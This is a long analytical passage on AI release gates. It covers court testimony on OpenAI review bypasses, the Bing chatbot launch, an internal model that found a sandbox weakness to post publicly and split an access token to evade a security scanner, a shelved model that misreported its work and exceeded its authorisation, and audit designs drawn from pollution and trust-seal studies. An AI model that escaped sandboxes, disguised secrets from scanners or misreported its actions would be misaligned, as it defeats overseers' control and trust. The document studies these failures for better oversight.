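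Microsoft at first denied using GPT-4 in the Indian tests, then confirmed it after the New Yorker article appeared. This establishes which model Microsoft used, but not whether it ignored advice from OpenAI or believed that a limited test needed no approval. Microsoft's statement that the board reviewed GPT-4 is compatible with Campbell's testimony, because the board could have reviewed it after the Indian tests but before the general release. That would have been too late to protect the model's first users.

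#### The model that Murati sent to the board

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified about a different model in a recorded deposition. She said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (Peters, 2026) reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account differed from Altman's. To be safe, she made sure the model went through the board.

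The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo gave a different account of the episode, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. Molo said this while questioning David Schizer, a paid expert on nonprofit governance. Schizer replied that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe, but he was giving an opinion on facts that Molo still had to prove.

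If both accounts concern the same model, Murati's sworn testimony is better evidence than a lawyer's premise, so the board probably did review the model. Peters does not report when the review took place or what the board found, so it is unclear whether the board finished before the release.

At the trial, Altman defended his honesty in general terms, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*). Murati now runs a rival AI company, which gives her an interest in the matter, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive when the board dismissed him in 2023 (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). A misunderstanding could also explain the difference between Altman's account and Kwon's.

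In Murati's version, the review requirement stayed in force because an executive checked a claimed exemption with its supposed source. If she had accepted the claim, OpenAI's records might have listed the model as legitimately exempt from review, and an outsider counting bypasses from those records would have missed this one.

The trial also covered the original release of ChatGPT. Shivon Zilis, a former board member, testified that the directors had "voiced extreme concern" that it was released without any communication with them. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him. Her testimony describes poor oversight, but the release would count as a bypass only if OpenAI's rules had required the directors' involvement.

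### Microsoft's launch of the Bing chatbot

In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in Bing to a limited group of users. It had already tested the system on users in India. By late November 2022, some of these users were describing problems on Microsoft's question-and-answer forum, according to Futurism. OpenAI had also warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses*.

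Microsoft launched the chatbot anyway. In a long exchange with Kevin Roose, a columnist for The New York Times, it generated messages stating that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape its restrictions and that it was in love with him. Microsoft and OpenAI then hurried to reassure the public (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft limited conversations to five turns because the chatbot tended to misbehave in long ones (Windows Central, *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India*).

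The Indian trial found at least some of the faults, but the launch went ahead. None of these accounts establishes whether the people who approved it had read the complaints, and a few forum posts are easy to overlook. If the approvers had seen the posts, they could have limited conversation length from the start. A trial can only work as a deployment filter if someone collects the results and has the authority to act on them.

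This was probably the same trial that Campbell described, or part of it, since both involved Bing in India in 2022. If so, a review by the Deployment Safety Board would have been a chance to look for these faults before the public encountered them. It is unclear whether the board would have found them, because long conversations were an unfamiliar risk at the time.

### Delays requested by OpenAI's safety committee

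Musk v. Altman also produced evidence of a safety review that delayed models. Zico Kolter chairs the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The committee can require the company to reduce risks and can halt a model's release. Kolter testified that it had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and that its requests for information or data before a final review had caused delays on many other occasions. He said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

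Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring into a for-profit corporation, quotes this testimony from the trial transcript and calls it encouraging. As a critic, the campaign has little reason to exaggerate how well the committee works. It also points out that the public does not know when or why the committee used its powers. Without those details, outsiders cannot tell which signal led to either delay or whether OpenAI improved the models in the meantime.

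The number of formal delays is hard to interpret on its own. If only two of the models the committee reviewed had serious faults, it might have caught both, but if ten did, the formal delays would have covered at most a fifth of them. The lack of pushback is also ambiguous, because OpenAI's managers may respect the committee's judgement, or the committee may request only delays it expects them to accept.

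The informal delays are a form of friction. Waiting for more data delays a sound model as much as a flawed one, and is worthwhile only if the data could change the decision. The committee's part-time members need to know what is happening inside the company to ask useful questions, but Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had any dedicated staff. In September 2026, all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also served on the board of the corporation they oversee.

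### The long-running model

OpenAI withdrew a model from internal use and later restored it in 2026. The model could work by itself for very long periods and had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known open problem in geometry. It had reached limited, monitored use by OpenAI's staff because the company's existing evaluations had not shown how it would behave during long tasks. The monitored trial served as a further filter and exposed two kinds of failure.

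In the first case, staff were testing the model on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but it followed the contest's instructions to submit them on GitHub. Its sandbox, a closed environment meant to prevent outside access, blocked this, so the model spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then opened a public pull request.

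Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier, so their records showed no escapes partly because they lacked the persistence to find one. OpenAI's sandbox was strong enough for these weaker models, but their good results were poor evidence about a more persistent model.

In the second failure, the model was trying to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem when a security scanner blocked it. The scanner had detected an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised fragments and rejoined them when its program ran. It wrote in its messages and recorded reasoning that the purpose was to get round the scanner. A monitor that examined one action at a time could miss this, because each step could look acceptable by itself.

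OpenAI paused access, turned the observed failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also built a monitor that examines the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has checked it. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity.

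One of the missed actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. It timed out before running, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. The replay also covered only failures that OpenAI already knew about, and a rerun does not always reproduce what the model did the first time. OpenAI's experience after restoring access is more informative. The company reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in several weeks of use, although its monitors could have missed some cases.

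The pause could not undo the disclosure of the model's method. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. Nobody seems to have been harmed, since the model disclosed only a training technique, but closing the request would have been just as ineffective if it had posted confidential data.

The repairs did not cover all of OpenAI's work with powerful models. One day after publishing its account, the company disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI later acknowledged that its monitors of models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required".

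### GPT-6.1 Astra

The Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to change its requirements for training as well as release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the company's latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, it described an alignment evaluation that could block a model even from internal use.

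Later that month, the company cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a report for The Wall Street Journal, calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release on safety grounds. OpenAI had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and Codex in October. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. In alignment tests, however, it did worse than its predecessor in two areas:

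- **Honesty about its work.** The model did not always tell users accurately what it had or had not done.
- **Staying within its authorisation.** It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, publicly explained the decision to shelve the model. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) attributes the decision to the company without naming the person or committee that made it. OpenAI decided to focus on the safety of future models, and the newspapers that broke the story reported no new release date.

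At the time of the GPT-4o update in April 2025, OpenAI used its evaluations of deception mostly to track progress, but in September 2026 poor results on deception helped stop a model that was more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI had promised this change after the GPT-4o update, although the Hugging Face incident had also given it a recent and very public reason to be careful.

The two decisions also differed in the type of warning. In 2025, some testers felt uneasy, while the favourable signals were numerical. In 2026, tests showed a decline from one version to the next. The cancellation is therefore evidence that OpenAI will act on a bad measurement, but not that it would now stop a launch because experienced testers felt uneasy.

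Cancelling this model may also have been easier than cancelling others. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra to customers only weeks earlier, so it already had a recent model to sell. The first model in a new line, or a new model in a line that a competitor had just overtaken, would have been harder to give up. Comparing a model with its predecessor can also mislead. If the predecessor's score was partly lucky, an equally good successor will tend to score worse, and if the predecessor was unsafe, a successor can match it and still be unsafe.

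Outsiders have no way to check whether the company was right about GPT-6.1 Astra, since they cannot use the model.

### What the cases can establish

The GPT-4o update is enough to disprove the claim that a model is safe to release whenever its evaluations are good and its first users are satisfied. Estimating how often the claim fails would require counting all the updates with equally good results, including those that caused no trouble. Estimating how often companies bypass deployment filters would likewise require counting all releases, including those that went through the filters.

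The way each case became public also limits what it can show.

| Case | How the details became public | Important missing information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Company's own account after a visible failure | How often testers' doubts about other updates proved correct |
| GPT-4 in India | Press investigation and court testimony | What a review would have found |
| Murati's account | Court testimony | Date and findings of the board's review |
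| Bing chatbot | Users' complaints and press reports | Whether those who approved the launch knew of the complaints |
| Safety committee's delays | Court testimony | Models, dates and reasons |
| Long-running model | Company's own account | Failures that the monitoring missed |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report that the company confirmed | Whether the model was in fact less safe in use |

Six of the seven cases involve OpenAI's release decisions or a review board that it shared with Microsoft, and the seventh involves a product built on its technology. A lawsuit forced OpenAI's current and former leaders to testify under oath, the company has published detailed accounts of some of its own failures, and its restructuring created public commitments that outside groups now monitor. These sources make its decisions easier to study, so the number of cases does not show that its gates fail, or hold,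 more often than those of other developers.

Uneven disclosure can reverse a comparison between companies. Suppose one company bypasses review 10 times and a lawsuit reveals six of those cases, while another bypasses review 40 times and only four cases become public. The second company would appear to outsiders to have the better record, despite having four times as many bypasses.

Announcements about pauses are just as hard to compare. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The announcements alone do not show whether Anthropic had better safeguards than OpenAI or accepted more risk.

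Not For Private Gain notes that Anthropic and Meta models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems after staff accidentally left them outside a sandbox. Meta also substituted one version of Llama 4 Maverick for another, which became public because users could compare the two. But no trial has required executives at either company to describe who approved a release and who objected.

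Litigation also affects which events at a single company come to light. Musk's lawyers had reason to look for broken rules and dishonest statements, while OpenAI's lawyers had reason to present evidence that oversight worked. Neither side had much reason to ask about a routine review in which the board read the results, found nothing wrong and approved a model that then worked as expected.

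## Gate designs that make bypass and gaming less rewarding

In most of the AI cases, the company that wanted to release a model also chose who reviewed it. Environmental regulators have the same problem when factories hire their own inspectors. Researchers tested a remedy in a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to file a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid an auditing firm, which measured air and water pollution on three visits and reported to the state's pollution control board. A firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and it could lose its licence for filing false reports. But a lenient auditor could expect more customers. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000,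 so some auditors probably didn't take all the readings.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, followed 473 plants for two years. They placed about half, chosen at random, under a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever they reported.
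- **Backchecks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

To measure the old system, the colleges also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. For airborne particles from boilers, these auditors reported 93% of plants within the legal limit, including 73% just below it. The colleges found 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings.

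Many auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported higher pollution under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved rather than just replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as a 28% cut in emissions. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and they had the most to fear from an honest report because the board kept its harshest penalties for extreme violations. In the year before the trial, the board had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants.

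The trial tested the four parts together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the backchecks. Without backchecks, auditors could take the higher pay and still invent readings.

A parallel experiment tested whether more checking would work without new incentives. The board increased its own inspections of some plants from roughly two a year to four, and 3ie (2019), which helped fund the research, reported that inspectors cited those plants for more violations. Compliance improved only modestly. According to a summary of the research grant on Grantome, the board had to inspect and threaten many additional plants to get a few to clean up. In 2015, Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. Software now picks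 the auditor, so neither the auditors nor the board's staff can influence the choice.

### Website trust seals

A gate can also mislead because of who applies to pass through it. In the late 1990s, organisations such as TRUSTe began selling websites a seal certifying that they met certain privacy standards. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) examined whether sites with a seal were more trustworthy than others. It used data from SiteAdvisor, a company Edelman served as an advisory board member. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a different email address to see which ones sent junk mail, and installed their downloads on isolated virtual computers to look for spyware.

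| Sites | Number | Failed SiteAdvisor's tests |
|---|---|---|
| With a TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 (5.4%) |
| Without a TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 (2.5%) |
| With a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) |
| Without a BBBOnLine privacy seal | 529,094 | 13,196 (2.5%) |

Sites with a TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to fail as sites without one. They still did worse when Edelman compared only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail.

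A seal is evidence that a site is sound only if sound sites are more likely to have one than flawed sites. In these data, 0.17% of the sound sites had a TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of the flawed ones. This can happen even if the certifier rejects flawed applicants more often than sound ones. Suppose TRUSTe accepted 90% of sound applicants and 80% of flawed ones, but flawed sites were 2.5 times as likely to apply. Flawed sites would then be 2.2 times as likely to have a seal, about the ratio Edelman found, and TRUSTe would reject about 11% of applicants. Replying to an early version of the study, TRUSTe (2006) defended its standards by reporting that 12% of applicants failed and that every successful one had to make changes first. Both claims could be true even if flawed sites were more likely to have a seal.

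Flawed sites had good reason to apply for TRUSTe's seal, because it could win them customers who would otherwise stay away. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and earned a fee only when it certified a site. It revoked two certificates in ten years. The seal's early reputation may have attracted worse applicants later. None of the 28 sites certified in January 1998 failed SiteAdvisor's later tests, but 3.4% of those certified in January 2006 did. The FTC (2015), the American consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual recertifications between 2006 and 2013.

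BBBOnLine examined applicants more closely, and only three of its 287 sites failed. If they had failed at the same rate as sites without its seal, about seven would have, so the difference could be chance. Its stricter review also had a backlog, and it eventually closed the privacy programme to new applicants.

SiteAdvisor tested for junk mail and harmful software, while TRUSTe's rules mostly covered privacy policies, so a site could obey every TRUSTe rule and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. Visitors who took TRUSTe's seal as a general sign of safety would have been wrong even if TRUSTe had enforced its rules perfectly.

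### Reviewers whom the applicant doesn't choose

When an AI developer picks and pays its evaluator, the evaluator has the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's factory auditors did. Having someone other than the developer appoint and pay the evaluator should therefore help in AI too, but Gujarat's audits were easier to check. The state's rules set a numerical limit for each pollutant, and another engineer could repeat a reading with the same equipment. Two competent, honest evaluators can disagree about whether a language model is deceptive, so paying them for agreement could penalize the one who noticed something new.

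Gujarat also had 42 auditing firms in the trial's first year. Few organisations can evaluate the most advanced AI models, and random assignment among three or four would often send the same evaluator back to the same developer. The Gujarat board could close a factory, but an honest report on an AI model changes little if nobody has to act on it.

Factories knew audit dates in advance, so they could run their pollution filters that day. Similarly, a model that can tell it is being tested can behave well during the test. The backchecks avoided this problem because the colleges came unannounced.

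In November 2026, OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They examine the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, under rules on conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and disputes. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published two months earlier, had recommended that such assessors have access similar to an employee's, work continuously, publish detailed reports at least every quarter, and have a clear way to escalate concerns.

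Access of this kind could reveal faults that no outside test would find, such as a monitor that staff had switched off. But the developer still decides who gets access, so an assessor that wants to return has a reason to soften its findings. In a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund, and an outside body would assign the assessors and repeat a random sample of their tests.

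### Designs for each failure

The table matches gate designs to the failures they address. Only the last row has support from a randomised trial, and that trial was about pollution.

| Failure | Design | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass | Require review by default, whatever route a system takes | Systems that nobody reports |
| Bypass | Review low-risk candidates quickly | Risky candidates labelled as low-risk |
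| Bypass | Record every exemption and let it expire | Renewals that nobody examines |
| Bypass | Compare systems in use with review records | Reviews that exist only on paper |
| Gaming | Keep a held-out test | Systems trained narrowly for that kind of test |
| Gaming | Limit or disclose the number of attempts | Attempts made privately on a similar test |
| Gaming | Retest the winner on fresh questions | Systems that suit the test better than real use |
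| Gaming | Sample systems after release | Rare faults, and harm done before anyone finds them |
| Captured reviewers | Separate their pay and appointment from the applicant | Faults that honest reviewers also miss |

#### Bypass

Quick review and record checks discourage bypass by different teams. Suppose a launch is worth 100 to any team, and the work and delay of review reduce a team's gain by 10. A sound project always passes, so its team gains 90 by going through review. A flawed project passes 30% of the time, so its team gains 20 on average. If nobody checks, either team can gain 100 by bypassing review. Bypass is worth an extra 10 to the team with the sound project and an extra 80 to the team with the flawed one.

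Halving the burden of review reduces these gains to 5 and 75. The sound team then has much less reason to bypass review, but little changes for the flawed team. To deter the flawed team, the organisation must find and cancel unreviewed launches. With the original review burden, a 10% chance of being caught is enough to deter the sound team, but deterring the flawed team takes an 80% chance. If a caught team lost a further 60 as well as the launch, a 50% chance would be enough. Real teams often don't know whether their product is flawed, so many would fall between these two cases.

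Requiring review by default closes bypass routes that the rules' writers didn't foresee. A city could require review of any system that handles residents' data, including the free tools and donations that purchasing rules miss. OpenAI applies a similar default to dangerous capabilities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* reports that the company has treated models as crossing a risk threshold when it could not rule out that they had, even without direct evidence.

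A fast route for low-risk candidates needs a check that they really are low-risk, or teams will describe risky products as safe. Reviewers could fully review a random tenth of the candidates that take this route. The route should also be easy to understand, since DORA found that teams performed better when they knew how to get a change approved.

An exemption can stay in force after the reason for it is gone. US federal agencies can avoid the yearly renewal of waivers by reclassifying a system, so an expiry rule should cover classifications too. OpenAI records why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable, including the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might fail. Letting an approval lapse when one of those conditions occurs could be a faster response than waiting for a fixed date. For example, approval of the public-assistance chatbot might lapse as soon as the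 agency let it submit applications.

A record check should start from a list of the systems in use, because a product that bypassed review may not appear in the review files. When matching every system to a review is too expensive, a random sample can reveal widespread bypass. If 5% of systems have no review, a sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Even complete records don't prove that a person reviewed anything. At Bashi AI, an agent approved changes through an engineer's account.

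#### Gaming

Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a model on 400 questions each, and every version has a true accuracy of 80%. The standard error of each score is 2 percentage points, so the best version will score about 83.7% on average. If the rules allow only three versions, the expected top score falls to 81.7%. If the developer instead retests the winner on 400 new questions, its expected score is 80%, however many versions were tested. Retesting therefore corrects the reported score better than limiting attempts does, and it requires new questions for only one model.

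Limiting the number of attempts gives developers less opportunity to search for a version that suits the test. Neither a retest with similar questions nor fresh votes on Arena would expose such a version. If developers disclose how many attempts they made, readers can take that into account when judging the result.

Sampling after release serves the same purpose as the backchecks in Gujarat. Reviewers grade a random sample of real sessions, using a monitor that was not used in training or selection. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 replies, they must grade about 30,000 replies. When the model games the test, developers can also reward it for honestly reporting that a task is unsolvable.

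### Simulating a deployment before release

Sampling after release finds faults only once users have met them. Deployment simulation, a method that OpenAI published in June 2026, tries to obtain similar evidence earlier by replaying old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Take a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with an existing model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
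2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for types of misbehaviour that nobody has listed before.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each type, and calculate how often it occurs. This is the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the same instructions and compare the results with the forecast.

The team could run a new version of the public-assistance chatbot on last month's questions from applicants and count how often it misstates an eligibility rule. The fifth step makes it harder to benefit from an overly favorable forecast, provided the developer publishes it before release.

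#### Accuracy

OpenAI's researchers tested the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing identifying information. They tracked 20 types of misbehaviour, such as lying about using tools. For GPT-5.4, they fixed the forecasts before looking at the real rates, although the method included an improvement made after the model's release. They made the forecasts for three earlier models retrospectively.

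OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically lead to a forecast of about 15 or 6.7. The simulation was best at anticipating large changes. When the rate of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, was right in seven of them.

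The simulation did less well against the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate on 11 of the 20 types, and its average score was no better. This is partly because many rates barely changed. Among the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, the simulation was more accurate on eight.

The simulation's worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but presents this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A gate that allowed up to 10 cases per 100,000 would have wrongly passed the model. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real systems rather than to changes in what users asked. They estimate that without those differences, the largest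 error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Models seem to have trouble recognising replayed conversations as tests. When asked to classify records, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, but at least 98.9% of records from each traditional test. The traditional tests had obvious features, such as exam-style questions.

#### Agents and outside auditors

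Agents are harder to simulate because they change files and visit websites. The original files may have since changed or been deleted, and an unreleased model with access to live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. This simulator had the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of earlier responses and read-only network access. When asked to pick the real session from a pair, a model chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to chance, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these resources.

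Evaluators outside OpenAI can't see its users' conversations, but they can replay public ones. The researchers tried this with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error factor rose from 1.75 to 2.44, and the method identified which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. An independent auditor could use this to roughly check a developer's forecast.

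#### Blind spots

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour rarer than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million, so developers still need experts who deliberately try to provoke failures. The simulation also covers only the next reply, so it can miss faults that develop over a long exchange. Old conversations may not resemble what people will ask of a more capable model. The ChatGPT study left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so it may miss faults common there.

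The grader can make mistakes too. To detect deception, it often relies on the model's written reasoning, which may not reveal the model's intentions. The replayed conversations could also leak into training, because they come from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. If that happened, good results might not carry over to new conversations.

Forecasts can be compared with real rates only for models that are released, which creates a selection effect. If a developer cancels a model because of an alarming forecast, nobody finds out whether the forecast was right. If the developer fixes the fault instead, the original forecast will look too pessimistic. The published accuracy therefore describes only models that OpenAI was willing to release, which may be easier to predict than those it rejects.

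### New gates with unmeasured effects

OpenAI's review stages of November 2026 put gates well before release. During research, models train without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and the company can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. For internal deployment, OpenAI tests alignment and monitors behaviour closely, and for external deployment it adds protection against public misuse.

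Earlier gates make sense if a model can do damage before anyone proposes to release it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, also warns that risks now emerge during development. But early gates slow experiments that would never have become products, and staff may try to classify work as a kind of research that needs less review.

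OpenAI also wants developers to write safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system's risks are acceptable. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which the company published in September 2026, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those used for aircraft and nuclear plants.

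A safety case can help reviewers because it connects each claim to evidence that they can question. But the team that wants approval chooses the evidence, so it can game the safety case. Reviewers could reduce this risk by picking a few claims at random and repeating the tests behind them, as the colleges did in Gujarat.

The US government has also created a gate. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this works as a licensing system in practice. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Anthropic's models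 returned on 1 July.

A voluntary gate could select as poorly as a trust seal, because developers that expect bad results can opt out. The threat of export controls makes opting out riskier, but companies have difficulty predicting an unwritten requirement. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) calls for a legal requirement that governments test the most advanced models before release. Developers would then be unable to opt out, though they could still fit their models to the tests.

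None of these gates has a published record of how many models entered, how many it stopped or changed, and how the models that passed compared with the rest. The government's framework may be the hardest to study. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### Cost, delay and leaked tests

Better gates cost more. In Gujarat, the new audits cost nearly twice as much as the old ones, not counting backchecks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to computing overhead during development, and predicts that customers will wait longer for new agents. A company with little money might not be able to meet the same standard, so a common fund or shared testing service could matter as much for competition as for independence.

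The inspection experiment in Gujarat suggests that organisations should look at incentives before paying for more checks. For example, an AI company could benefit more from repeating a random fifth of its evaluations than from adding another committee to read the same results.

Held-out tests become less useful as their questions leak. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 80%, but a tenth of the 400 test questions have leaked and it answers all of those correctly. Its expected score rises to 82%. The increase is only one standard error, so an evaluator would probably not notice it in a single test. Evaluators can retire old questions and compare results on old and new ones, though writing good replacements takes time. Recent conversations can be replayed as a steady supply of new test cases, as long as the developer keeps them out of training.

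### The thousand projects with better gates

The earlier example of 1,000 projects, 200 of them flawed, helps assess the objection that stricter gates drive more teams to bypass them. In that example, review stopped 70% of the flawed projects that went through it, and friction made 30% of the sound ones give up. The table starts from the case in which 10% of the sound projects and 50% of the flawed ones bypass review. "Lower friction" reduces the share of sound projects in review that give up to 10%. "Less bypass" reduces the share that bypass review to 5% of the sound projects and 10% of the flawed ones. All of these percentages are invented.

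| Case | Sound systems shipped | Flawed systems shipped | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 584 | 130 | 18.2% |
| Lower friction | 728 | 130 | 15.2% |
| Less bypass | 572 | 74 | 11.5% |
| Lower friction and less bypass | 724 | 74 | 9.3% |
| The same, but quicker review stops only 60% of flawed projects | 724 | 92 | 11.3% |
| Stricter review with more bypass | 544 | 166 | 23.4% |

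Reducing friction alone saves 144 sound projects but stops no more flawed ones. Reducing bypass nearly halves the number of flawed systems that ship, but 12 fewer sound ones ship because more teams face a slow review. Making both changes lets more sound systems and fewer flawed ones ship. The changes are still worthwhile if quicker review is somewhat less accurate, as in the fifth row.

In the last row, review stops 85% of the flawed projects that go through it, but 40% of the sound ones in review give up. Bypass rises to 20% of all sound projects and 80% of all flawed ones. The gate is more accurate, yet 36 more flawed systems ship. The number that ship falls below the original 130 only if fewer than about 59% of flawed projects bypass this gate. Stricter gates therefore don't always backfire, but a company that raises its standards should also check whether more products are avoiding review.

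Sampling after release could remove some of the remaining flawed systems. If it removed half of the 74 in the fourth row, 37 would be left among 761 systems, or 4.9%. People would already have used the 37 withdrawn systems, so the harm would depend on how quickly sampling revealed their faults.
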